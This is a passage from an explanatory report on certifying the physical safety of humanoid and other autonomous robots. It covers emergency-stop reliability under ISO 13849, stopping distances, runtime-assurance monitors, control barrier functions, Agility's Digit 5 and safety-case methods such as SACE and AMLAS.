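A fall can therefore count as the failure of a safety function, and the decision tree in ISO 13849-1 gives the reliability that function needs. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* applies this method to the injuries that a falling robot of more than 30 kilograms can cause. The article shares its text with a blog by Universal Robots, which sells competing robot arms, but the method is standard. For someone who works beside the robot all shift and couldn't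 dodge it, the tree gives performance level c if the likely injury would heal and level e if it wouldn't. A robot that ran continuously and had one dangerous fall a year would fail about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is too often even for level a, the lowest.

### A certified cell around a walking robot

Ding and colleagues built a work cell to test the limits of existing methods. A G1 walks between two workstations along a conveyor, picking up a one-inch cube and dropping it off. The workspace measures about 3 metres by 1.5 metres, and the conveyor encloses most of it. Operators can reach it from only one side, which has a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anything crossing it.

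If someone breaks the beams or presses the emergency stop button, a safety input module passes the signal to a safety controller, which sends the robot a stop command by radio. The command uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers each message, adds a checksum and sets a time limit, so that safety messages can travel over an ordinary network. The robot must then reach a balanced stand and hold it until a person resets the system.

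Up to this point, the chain closely resembles a conventional emergency stop, and an assessor could calculate its failure rate in the same way. But the G1 cell has no contactors to cut the power. It relies instead on the radio link, a program that receives the command and Unitree's own balancing software.

The receiving program is a software version of an industrial controller that runs on the G1's onboard Linux computer. It is written in a standard industrial programming language, so a safety engineer can at least read how it handles the command. But the computer is commercial hardware without a safety rating, so the program can't have a performance level. Moving it to a safety-rated computer would be a conventional, if expensive, improvement. The harder problem begins where the program hands the command to the balancing software, the interface at which Ding and colleagues locate the fail-passive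 gap. Nobody has established how often the balancing software fails, what share of its faults the robot would detect, or how it behaves after a fault. Without its failure rate, the whole chain has no PFHD, however good the other parts are.

The G1 also has a laser scanner that makes it stop for obstacles. Ding and colleagues leave this function out of their safety argument because they haven't shown how reliable it is or whether it would fail independently of everything else.

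### Twelve successful stops

The robot also has to stop if it loses contact with the safety controller. If no valid message arrives within a set time of at most 192 milliseconds, it goes to a balanced stand by itself. Ding and colleagues ran three trials of each of four failures: switching off the wireless access point, unplugging the wired link behind it, disconnecting an antenna and stopping the safety controller. The G1 reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell.

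This is an improvement on a robot that collapses when its radio link fails, but twelve trials are very few. With no failures, they show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 22 percent, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05. For each of the four methods, which had three trials, the limit is 63 percent. If people triggered a stop once an hour, performance level d would require fewer than one failure in a million stops, and showing that by testing would take three million stops without a fall.

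Those stops would also have to begin at different points in the step, on different floors and with different loads. Ding and colleagues give no results by phase of the step. They have demonstrated the response to a lost connection, but they haven't yet reported how reliably the robot stops when a person walks in, which is the cell's main safety function. They planned 20 to 30 trials for each of several other situations, including a person entering while the robot walks or picks up the cube, but left the reliability results to a later study.

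### How far away the person has to be

A light curtain protects people only if the machine stops before they can get from the curtain to the danger. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

S = K·T + C

K is a person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimetres per second for walking. T is the total time from detection to standstill. C allows for a hand or arm that gets partly through the curtain before being detected. Ding and colleagues calculate C as 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30 millimetres, C is 128 millimetres.

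The table shows where the time goes in the G1 cell.

| Stage | Time in milliseconds | Can existing methods certify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 | Yes |
| Safety controller processes it | 15 to 40 | Yes |
| Stop command travels by radio | 30 to 39 measured, 192 at most | Yes |
| Robot receives the command | 5 to 20 | No |
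| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 300 to 1,000 | No |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, including the radio delay they measured, so K·T is 1.76 metres before C is added. However, the system tolerates a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it reacts, and they name this timeout as the upper bound. With this timeout in the sum, T is about 1.27 seconds and K·T is about 2.0 metres. The larger distance is the better basis for a safety distance because the radio link may be slower in use than it was in the tests.

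Even 1.27 seconds may be too short. The slowest of the twelve stops took 1.3 seconds, although the timeout and the longest measured stopping time add up to only about 1.2 seconds. The difference is small, but it shows that a worst case estimated from a few measurements is uncertain.

Both distances are large for such a small cell. If the curtain runs along the 3-metre side, the space behind it is only 1.5 metres deep, so the robot would be too close even at the far edge. Moving the curtain out 2 metres would solve this, but it would add 6 square metres to a 4.5-square-metre cell. If the curtain runs along the 1.5-metre side, the robot would have to stay in the back metre or so. Almost all of this distance comes from the robot. The four stages that existing methods can certify take at most 100 milliseconds at the measured radio delay, enough for a person to walk 16 centimetres.

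The formula also assumes that the hazard stays in place, but the robot may be walking towards the person. At half a metre per second, it could cover another 64 centimetres in 1.27 seconds, and at its top speed about 2.5 metres. Ding and colleagues deal with this by restricting the robot's speed and route, and they don't present the resulting distance as certified. A different floor could also change the required distance. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, for a four-legged robot, tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes or uneven floors.

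### Predicting whether a stop will work

Many studies examine how robots can keep their balance. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of them on physical safety, and found a trend towards controllers that can handle falls and broken hardware. Ding and colleagues observe that research on legged robots mostly aims to keep them upright or limit the damage from a fall, not to certify a commanded stop.

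In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) assume that pressing the stop button hands control to a fixed fallback controller, which is meant to bring the robot to a standing posture. For each state of the robot, they define the probability that it will reach that posture within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overextended joint. A state counts as stoppable if this probability is above a chosen threshold. A neural network, called the monitor, continuously estimates the probability, and the robot stops automatically when the estimate drops too low.

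To train the monitor, the researchers recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They replayed moments from these recordings in a simulator, triggered the fallback at each one and noted whether the fallback succeeded. They then focused further trials on the kinds of moment the monitor had misjudged. In simulation, this focus cut the number of trials by more than 40 percent with little loss of accuracy.

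In simulation, the fallback controller failed in about 35 percent of emergency stops started from evenly spaced moments in the real robot's recordings, which suggests a similar failure rate for a stop at a random time. Typically, an arm hit something while the legs stood still, because the controller did not account for the robot's surroundings. The study therefore gives stronger evidence about collisions during a stop than about falls in mid-step.

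On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor detected 94.1 percent of the unstoppable moments but raised false alarms in 30.0 percent of the stoppable ones, which would interrupt work constantly. In simulation, raising the floor's friction reduced the share of unstoppable moments it detected from 88.8 to 74.7 percent, because the robot's feet gripped instead of slipping slightly, and the robot tipped over their edges.

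Adjusting the monitor's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At the most cautious setting tested in simulation, the monitor caught 99.4 percent of unstoppable moments and judged 62 percent of stoppable ones correctly. Sun and colleagues argue that catching more than 99 percent satisfies safety integrity level 2. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, that is true only for functions used at most about once a year. For functions in frequent or continuous use, level 2 requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If a robot got into an unstoppable state once an hour and the monitor missed 0.6 percent of these, the monitor would fail 6 × 10⁻³ times per hour, which is 6,000 times the limit.

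Three of the four Siemens researchers who built the G1 cell also worked on the monitor. They are more cautious in the later paper, where they expect such a monitor to reduce the remaining risk but not to provide a certifiable PFHD by itself.

### Sitting down before the power goes off

A robot can also get into a posture that needs no power. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes two kinds of stop for Spot, the company's four-legged robot. One cuts power to the motors immediately. The other cuts it after the robot "attempts" to stop and sit down. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* encourages users to choose the second where possible, because Spot drops when its motors suddenly lose power. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility's newest Digit drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

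Once a robot is sitting or kneeling securely, it is safe without power, and contactors with a known failure rate can keep the power off. The balancing software then has to work only for the second or two it takes the robot to get down, instead of until somebody arrives. The descent still has no certifiable failure rate, though. A controlled fall has the same limitation and also needs empty floor.

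Designers can get a certifiable failure rate by accepting that the robot may fall. A simple timer could cut the power after two seconds, whether or not the robot had sat down, and engineers could calculate how often the timer and contactors would fail. The robot might then topple, so people would have to stay out of its reach, which for a G1 means more than 1.27 metres plus any distance it covers before falling.

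### Safety-rated computers and reliable legs

Agility is working with the chipmaker Nvidia on a safety-rated onboard computer. An Nvidia inspection programme will evaluate Agility's software, computing systems and cybersecurity against standards including IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, according to Humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter*. Such a computer can have a certifiable rate of random hardware failures, which the computer in Ding and colleagues' G1 lacked. But Agility describes using it to detect people, which is a different job from keeping the robot upright. Better hardware also wouldn't remove mistakes in the balancing software.

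A humanoid also needs its leg motors to stay standing, so an assessor has to include their failures in the calculation. The G1 has six joints in each leg. Suppose the failure of any one of them causes a fall, and each has a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years. Together, the twelve joints would fail about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, so the robot would reach only performance level a, even with perfect software. To reach level d, each joint would have to average about 1,400 years between dangerous failures. Backup motors or a way to stand safely on a failed joint could help, but either would make the robot more complex.

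### Wheels

A humanoid upper body on a wide wheeled base avoids most of these problems. With enough wheels and a low centre of mass, the robot stays upright without power, and spring-loaded brakes can hold it still. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, gives active balance as the first reason humanoids are more complex than the mobile robots already common in warehouses.

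The designer has to make sure that braking doesn't tip the robot over. The robot starts to tip when its deceleration exceeds g × b/h, where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front edge of the base and h is the height of the centre of mass. If b is 0.3 metres and h is 0.8 metres, the limit is about 3.7 metres per second squared. Braking at 3 metres per second squared from a speed of 1 metre per second takes a third of a second and 17 centimetres. An engineer can check these numbers for the heaviest load and the worst arm position, and then calculate a PFHD for the brakes and contactors in the usual way.

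Of the approaches that let people work close to the robot, only a wheeled base that stays upright without power allows the failure rate of the whole stop to be certified with existing methods. However, a wheeled robot can't climb stairs or step over a pallet. A base that balances on two wheels lacks the safety advantage because it also falls without power. Sharif (2026) notes in *Rethinking robotic safety* that falls and balance recovery fit neither the standards for robot cells nor those for driverless trucks, and that a standard for balancing robots is still a draft. Sharif's company, 3Laws, works on the kind of software-based safety that the article recommends.

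### Cars and drones

Other robots lack a passive safe state because of where they are. A driverless car that loses power in the fast lane of a motorway becomes an obstacle. Its safe state may be a stop at the roadside, so its steering, brakes and perception have to keep working until it gets there.

A four-rotor drone is a closer match to the humanoid. If its motors stop 30 metres up, it hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at roughly 24 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. It needs its flight software to land safely, as the humanoid needs its software to stay balanced. But a drone can carry a parachute with its own sensor, battery and release. Engineers can test that mechanism separately and estimate how often it fails, whatever software flies the drone. The parachute needs enough height to open, so it doesn't protect people under a low-flying drone. A walking humanoid never has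 enough height for one, because it has less than a metre and a half to fall.

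## Putting a certified boundary around uncertified autonomy

A drone's parachute can protect people even if nobody can show that the drone's flight software is safe. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to controllers in general. Engineers leave the capable controller uncertified, add a much simpler system that can override it, and certify only the simpler system. If this works, a maker can retrain a robot's neural network every week without redoing the safety analysis.

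### How the simpler system takes over

The complex controller, which may be a robot foundation model, proposes an action many times a second. A monitor compares the robot's state, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest person, with a limit that engineers worked out in advance. While the state is within the limit, a switching rule passes the proposed action to the motors. Otherwise, it hands control to a simple fallback routine, such as braking in a straight line, that engineers have verified by conventional methods.

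The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a wheeled robot approaches a standing worker at 1.5 metres per second and must stop half a metre away. It brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 56 centimetres to stop. The monitor checks the distance ten times a second, and the brakes take another tenth of a second to respond. Together, these delays can add 30 centimetres, so the switching limit has to be at least 1.36 metres from the worker. If the limit were 1 metre, the monitor would still detect the danger, but the robot could come within 14 centimetres of the worker.

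Brakes twice as strong would reduce the limit to 1.08 metres, so a better fallback gives the complex controller more freedom. Engineers work out the full set of states from which the fallback can succeed, allow for delays and measurement errors, and keep the robot inside that set.

The failure rates of the monitor, the switch and the fallback add up as they do for an emergency stop. The sum excludes the complex controller's failure rate, although a poor controller makes the robot rely on the other parts more often. The controller can be excluded only if it can't disable those parts. If all the software shares one computer, a crash could stop the monitor at the moment the robot needs it, so designers give the monitor its own processor and power supply, or at least a strictly separated part of the chip.

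### From Simplex to fighter aircraft

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this design in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software while a system was running. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the older 747, which have a long service record. Sha's rule is that the 777 should fly under its normal controller, but only in conditions where the secondary one could keep it stable.

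Sha's group also demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, which engineers also use to model a walking robot. When faulty experimental software began to let the pendulum fall, a simple controller caught it. This shows that a fallback doesn't have to switch the power off. But a balancing fallback is much harder to verify for a humanoid, which has dozens of joints and touches the floor at changing points, than for a pendulum on a cart, whose state can be described with four numbers.

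The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried a related system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The complex controller here is a human pilot, who may have lost consciousness. The system has saved more than ten pilots. Its designers gave not interfering with the pilot a higher priority than avoiding the ground, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting ordinary low flying.

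An F-16 is easier to monitor than a factory robot because the terrain it must avoid is fixed and already mapped. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, and in 2021 revised it to cover aircraft more generally. The standard offers a way to use functions too complex for conventional certification if the parts that limit their behaviour are dependable enough.

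### A formula for slowing down

Switching abruptly to a fallback is often more drastic than necessary. A control barrier function lets engineers limit the complex controller gradually instead. They choose a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. They then permit only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If h starts out positive, it never becomes negative.

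For the robot approaching a standing worker, h can be the distance d minus the half-metre gap. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt is −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α at 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre, and 0.1 metres per second at 0.6 metres. A program called a safety filter reduces any faster command to the limit and leaves other commands unchanged.

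Raising α to 2 would let the robot keep its full speed until it was 1.25 metres away. But it would have to brake at 3 metres per second squared, and its brakes can manage only 2. The proof assumes perfect brakes, so it would not hold for this robot. Engineers therefore have to include braking distance and delay in h for real machines.

The worker may also move. If the worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the condition with α at 1 becomes v ≤ d − 2.1. The robot has to be stationary when the worker is 2.1 metres away and back away if the worker comes closer. A robot against a wall can't back away, so the condition leaves it no permitted action. Industrial standards require only that the hazardous movement has stopped by the time the person arrives.

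### Fences, distances and gentle contact

Factories already put boundaries around robots whose control software nobody has certified. The simplest is a fence with a gate that cuts the power when opened, but it takes up floor space and keeps people from working with the robot. According to Claims Journal, Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said it was impossible to fill a warehouse with 150 robots if each one needed a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

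Speed and separation monitoring protects people by keeping a safe distance between them and the robot instead of using a fence. Safety-rated sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows or stops so that nobody can reach it while it is moving dangerously. The required distance is calculated from the same walking speed and stopping time as for a light curtain. eWeek's *Nvidia's New 'Halos' System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* (2026) describes shutting down whenever a person gets too close as safe but bad for productivity. If workers pass a robot 20 times an hour and each pass interrupts it for 30 seconds, it loses a sixth of its working time.

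Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. ISO/TS 15066, a specification that ISO published in 2016 and has since absorbed into its main standard for industrial robots, gives limits for different parts of the body. A robot may press on a person's chest with up to 140 newtons, or up to 280 newtons in a brief impact. The specification models the impact as a collision with a spring, which gives a maximum speed of

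v = F / √(k·μ)

F is the force limit, and k is the stiffness of the body part, which is 25,000 newtons per metre for the chest. μ is m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the two colliding masses and the person's is taken as 40 kilograms. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may move at up to about 0.63 metres per second. Agility's Digit 5 weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms), according to Koetsier (2026) in *Agility Launches Digit 5*. If its whole mass moved together, the limit would be about 0.32 metres per second, less than a quarter of a person's normal walking speed.

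Force limits work best for light arms with rounded surfaces. They don't make a sharp tool or a hot part safe, because either can injure someone at a force well below the limit. Limiting a humanoid's walking speed does little to make a fall less dangerous, because gravity supplies the energy.

### Digit 5

Agility Robotics wants Digit 5 to achieve what it calls "cooperative safety", which means working in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without barriers. The design is therefore closer to speed and separation monitoring than to force limiting.

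Digit 5 uses learned software to detect people from the data its cameras and other sensors collect. The robot then walks around the person, stops or sits down, depending on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected", according to Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, whom Tangermann quotes. Lights and sounds warn people before the robot moves, and Koetsier writes that an independent safety controller backs up the system. The safety controller on an earlier Digit was meant to step in if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision, which is how Simplex divides the work.

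The human detection runs on Nvidia's safety-rated computer, IGX Thor. Part of its chip, the "safety island", is physically isolated from the processors that run AI software and has its own power, clock and connections. Nvidia rates this part as capable of safety integrity level 3, the second highest of four. The rating doesn't cover the chance that a neural network on the main processors fails to detect a crouching worker.

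Agility has also added equipment outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics, which supplies a portable stop control for a human manager and systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. For example, a camera above a blind corner could alert Digit to someone outside its own cameras' view.

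Outside assessment of these parts has gone to different depths:

| Part | Assessment outside Agility | What remains Agility's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's computing platform | Nvidia cites assessments by the German testing companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland | That the platform is suitable for Digit's particular safety functions |
| Digit's safety software and AI components | Nvidia's inspection lab is examining them; certification by another body has to follow | That the robot detects people reliably enough to work without barriers |
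| An earlier Digit on one customer's production line | Approval by a test laboratory that the US workplace safety agency recognises | That Digit 5, with new legs and sensors, is also safe |

Nvidia's lab is accredited as an inspection body, but Nvidia also sells the platform that Digit uses. The company distinguishes the lab's inspection certificate from final certification, which a partner has to obtain from an outside agency. Digit had not yet obtained final certification when Nvidia announced the platform in June 2026.

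The earlier robot's approval is stronger evidence, but it supports a smaller claim. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* says the laboratory approved Digit in a customer's commercial production line. Pearl (2026), in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, dates the company's announcement to November 2025. The robots Agility had deployed by then had barriers around them, so the approval can't show how well Digit detects people in the open.

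Koetsier, Pearl and Claims Journal all report Digit 5's battery life and lifting capacity, but none reports how often the robot misses a person or falls during a stop, which are the rates that matter most for the company's claim. The fallback of walking away and sitting down also depends on the legs and the balancing software, so it is nearly as complex as ordinary walking.

Agility has left time to gather evidence. In August, eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that the first units would reach customers in December 2026 and that wider deployment would follow after Agility had collected operating and safety data. At the September launch, the date for early access was mid-2027.

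### Other published designs

Nvidia has published a more detailed architecture than Agility has. It describes a system that monitors a workplace through fixed cameras. Learned software tracks people and vehicles, and a second program combines the views from several cameras and discards late reports. A small program on the safety island can then slow the robot, stop it or temporarily switch off some of its onboard safety functions. This small program is a finite state machine, with a short list of situations and a fixed response to each, so an assessor can check it completely.

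Another monitor checks for conditions that may make the learned software unreliable, such as a blocked camera, a lost connection or lighting unlike that in the training data. When it detects one, the robot's onboard safety functions come back on.

Nvidia's example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard sensors mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. If the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system mutes those sensors and the forklift works at full speed. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept, which is less than certifying an installed system. The arrangement solves the speed problem, but it lets learned perception turn off a protection that would otherwise have stopped the forklift, so failing to detect a worker becomes a dangerous failure of the safety system.

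1X relies more on the robot's body to protect people. Its household humanoid, NEO, weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft covering and tendon-driven joints. The chest formula would limit a rigid robot of that weight to about 0.43 metres per second, only a third faster than Digit 5. The soft covering lowers k, which allows a higher speed. This protection works even if the robot hasn't detected anyone, but it doesn't help if NEO drops a pan of boiling water.

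Google DeepMind combines the approaches. It trains its Gemini Robotics models to recognise unsafe requests, and in 2025 it described connecting its embodied-reasoning model to separate low-level controllers that handle collisions, forces and stability. The robot's maker has to supply those controllers, so a safety result for the model is little evidence of how safe any particular robot is.

### What the monitor has to detect

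A barrier function guarantees a distance only if the robot measures that distance correctly. If the sensors overestimate the distance to the worker by 30 centimetres, the robot from the earlier example comes within 20 centimetres instead of 50. If they miss the worker altogether, the filter has no distance to enforce and permits full speed, even though its proof is still valid.

Safety laser scanners don't use learned perception. A scanner sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane and reports anything that interrupts it, and assessors can calculate its reliability. But it can't distinguish a person from a pallet, and it can miss an arm reaching over the plane. A robot that stops for everything is of little use in a crowded aisle or when its job is to pick up the pallet. Makers add learned perception to make the robot more useful, but they then have to show how often it misses people, which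 takes millions of hours of testing at the higher performance levels.

Software that checks for unfamiliar input can help with some of the learned detector's failures. Darkness and steam change the whole image, so the software can notice them fairly easily. But a worker partly hidden behind a trolley may produce an ordinary-looking image that the detector still gets wrong. Combining a camera with a scanner or a thermal sensor gives better protection, as long as the same situation doesn't cause both to fail.

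### Harms that depend on meaning

A robot that slowly holds out a kitchen knife to a small child can satisfy every limit on speed, force and distance. Kim and colleagues use a knife handover to show that physical safety filters can't detect this kind of danger. Software that can identify why the handover is dangerous is too slow to prevent a collision.

They distinguish action safety, such as avoiding collisions, from decision safety, which depends on context, as in the knife handover. They add human-centred safety, which concerns whether people find the robot predictable and can judge how far to trust it. A robot that changes direction unexpectedly could cause an accident without breaking any distance rule.

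A February 2026 proposal places modular guardrails outside the foundation model. One layer monitors perception, planning and control. A second layer intervenes through two gates. The "decision gate" rejects unsafe plans, such as handing over a knife, and makes the planner try again. The "action gate" checks the motor commands for the approved plan and applies physical limits as a last resort. Engineers can update or verify each module separately, and the model can't bypass them.

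The rival view is that developers should train safety into the model. Supporters can point to language models, which training has made much less likely to give harmful answers. A well-trained robot would also propose fewer dangerous actions, so its guardrails would interrupt it less often, and it might avoid harms that nobody had thought to write a rule against. Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour. They object that, with training alone, nothing stops unsafe commands from reaching the motors when the training fails, and that training data contain few examples of the rare accidents that matter most.

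Both approaches have reduced unsafe behaviour in tests. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard, an external guardrail that turns general safety rules into formal constraints for the robot's current surroundings. When attackers tried to make robots carry out harmful plans, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans executed from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent. In *SafeVLA* (2025), Zhang and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model with penalties for unsafe behaviour. Compared with the best earlier method, the model scored about 84 percent lower on a cumulative measure of safety violations and performed tasks slightly better.

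The tests differ too much to tell from these numbers which approach is better. Both improvements are large, but they leave failure rates far above those of a certified safety function. At a 2.5 percent failure rate, a robot successfully attacked once a day would carry out an unsafe plan about every 40 days.

The case for guardrails is strongest at the action gate, where engineers can write the limits as numbers. At the decision gate, the judge is often another large model, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can hallucinate or be manipulated. An uncertified judge outside the robot's model adds a second chance to catch a mistake, but it doesn't create a certified boundary. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe a general trade-off between covering many harms with weak enforcement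 and covering a few with strong enforcement. Their own guardrail, which supervises conversational systems in settings such as autism therapy, has no formal guarantees because social norms are hard to turn into measurable limits.

### The price of caution

Every safety margin limits what the robot can do. If perception, planning and the action gate each add 40 centimetres for the same uncertainty about a person's position, the robot stays 80 centimetres further away than it needs to. In a narrow aisle, it may not be able to pass. Kim and colleagues propose coordinating the layers so that they don't each add a margin for the same uncertainty. This weakens the separation between modules, since changing one could then mean checking the others.

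False alarms cause a similar problem. A factory manager would have good reason to loosen or turn off a robot's stop monitor if it raised false alarms as often as the one for the G1. The designers of the F-16 system feared that pilots would do the same with theirs.

### More tasks or more places

Even without a fence, a certified boundary can keep new tasks from adding to the assessor's work. A wheeled robot with a safety scanner and spring-loaded brakes could learn a thousand new sorting tasks, and the assessor would still only need to check the scanner, the brakes and the limits on speed and load. This assumes that the tasks introduce no new hazards and that the robot remains useful while stopping for everything in its path.

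Digit 5 doesn't get the full benefit of the separation, because its monitor relies on learned perception and its fallback relies on legs that have to keep balancing. Agility can still retrain the software that sorts parts without changing the software that detects people, so the assessment of the detector needn't start over for each new task.

A certified boundary can let a robot take on more tasks with little extra assurance work, but taking the robot to more places makes the boundary itself harder to certify. A detector that works in a bright warehouse has to be validated again among hospital beds or in a shop full of children, and a legged robot has to be able to stop safely on each new floor.

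## Arguing that a robot is safe, and keeping the argument true

A robot that moves from a warehouse to a hospital needs new tests, but no standard specifies them for most such moves. The maker can choose the tests and then argue in writing that the results show the robot is safe enough. An independent assessor looks for flaws in the argument. Engineers call the argument and its evidence a safety case.

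The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a fire in a reactor at Windscale. The reasoning, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), is that a regulator can set a goal, but the people who build and run a plant know best how to reach it, and that detailed rules tend to fall behind in a fast-changing industry. Britain's offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash, and, most recently, high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

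### A safety case for a hospital robot

Suppose a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry medicines from its pharmacy to six wards. The robot weighs 120 kilograms when loaded and drives at up to 1 metre per second. Its safety case starts with the claim that the robot is safe enough to make these deliveries on these routes, at that speed, among patients, staff and visitors. Those conditions are the robot's operating domain, and they form the claim's context. The maker and the hospital must also define "safe enough". They might agree that the robot must injure people no more often than porters with trolleys do.

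The maker then divides the claim into smaller ones until a test or an analysis can support each of them.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The maker knows the ways in which the robot could hurt someone | Workshops with nurses and porters, and two weeks of watching porters at work | Nobody watched at night |
| The robot stops before it hits anyone standing or walking in its path | A safety laser scanner and brakes at performance level d, and measured stopping distances | The testers used a dry floor |
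| The robot stops for the outstretched foot of a seated patient, which is below the scanner's beam | A learned camera detector stopped the robot in all 3,000 staged trials | Staff wearing shoes played the patients |
| The robot stays safe in unplanned situations, such as a fire alarm | It pulls over to the wall and stops, as drills on every route confirmed | A parked robot could block a bed |

An assessor can challenge this argument at several points. The test report may describe an older version of the software. The evidence may be accurate but too weak for its claim. All four claims may be true without supporting the main one, because none of them covers a robot that hands over the wrong medicine.

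The weakest step is in the third row, which relies on the unstated assumption that staff in shoes can stand in for patients. If the detector misses none of 3,000 feet in trials with staff, we can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 such feet. At that rate, a robot that meets an outstretched foot once a week should run one over at most about once in 19 years. But hospital patients often wear bandages, or socks the colour of the floor. If a quarter of the feet look like that and the detector misses 1 in 50 of them, the robot could run over a foot about every 3.3 years, even though the trial results were correct. A hospital with 20 such robots would have an accident about every two months.

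Once an assessor has found the gap, the maker can run more trials with bandaged feet. It could also fit a second safety scanner a few centimetres above the floor, which would detect feet without any learned software. The robot might then stop at every raised door sill, but the safety argument would no longer depend on its weakest step.

### How the main methods divide the work

The University of York has published much of the guidance on building such arguments for autonomous systems. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the robot as a whole, and is the current edition of a method first issued in 2022. SACE has eight stages, from describing where the robot will work, through finding hazards and writing requirements, to verification. Each stage comes with a pattern, a template argument that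 the maker fills in for a particular robot.

SACE splits the main claim into two. The robot must be safe inside its stated operating context, and it must remain safe when it ends up outside that context. For the second claim, the maker has to show that the robot can recognise the boundary, cope with crossing it and follow a strategy that keeps the risk low outside. The hospital robot would need these abilities if smoke filled the corridor. SACE also marks the points where a claim needs a further argument about confidence, including the list of hazards, which may be incomplete.

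SACE stops at the level of individual components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), covers learned components such as the foot detector. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. If verification shows that the model fails in some condition, the developers may have to get more data or even rewrite the requirement.

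In the requirements stage, developers turn a requirement about the real world into measurable limits on a network's output. In an AMLAS example, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The network marks each pedestrian with a box, so the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. That rule doesn't cover pedestrians the network fails to mark, so the developers also need a limit on misses. Each translation can lose part of the original meaning, so an assessor should check it as carefully as the test results.

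AMLAS takes the robot's overall safety requirements as given and records this as an assumption. It concentrates on models that engineers train offline on labelled examples. Even within those limits, applying it takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector of an emergency braking system in a simulator, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces for this one component.

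Assessors can use UL 4600 to check a finished safety case, whereas York's documents help a maker write one. The American safety organisation UL first published this standard for autonomous products in 2020, mainly with self-driving vehicles in mind. It contains long lists of topics, and the safety case has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Conformity means that the argument covers the required topics. The standard sets no maximum accident rate and no minimum number of test miles, so a buyer can't infer a particular failure rate from conformity.

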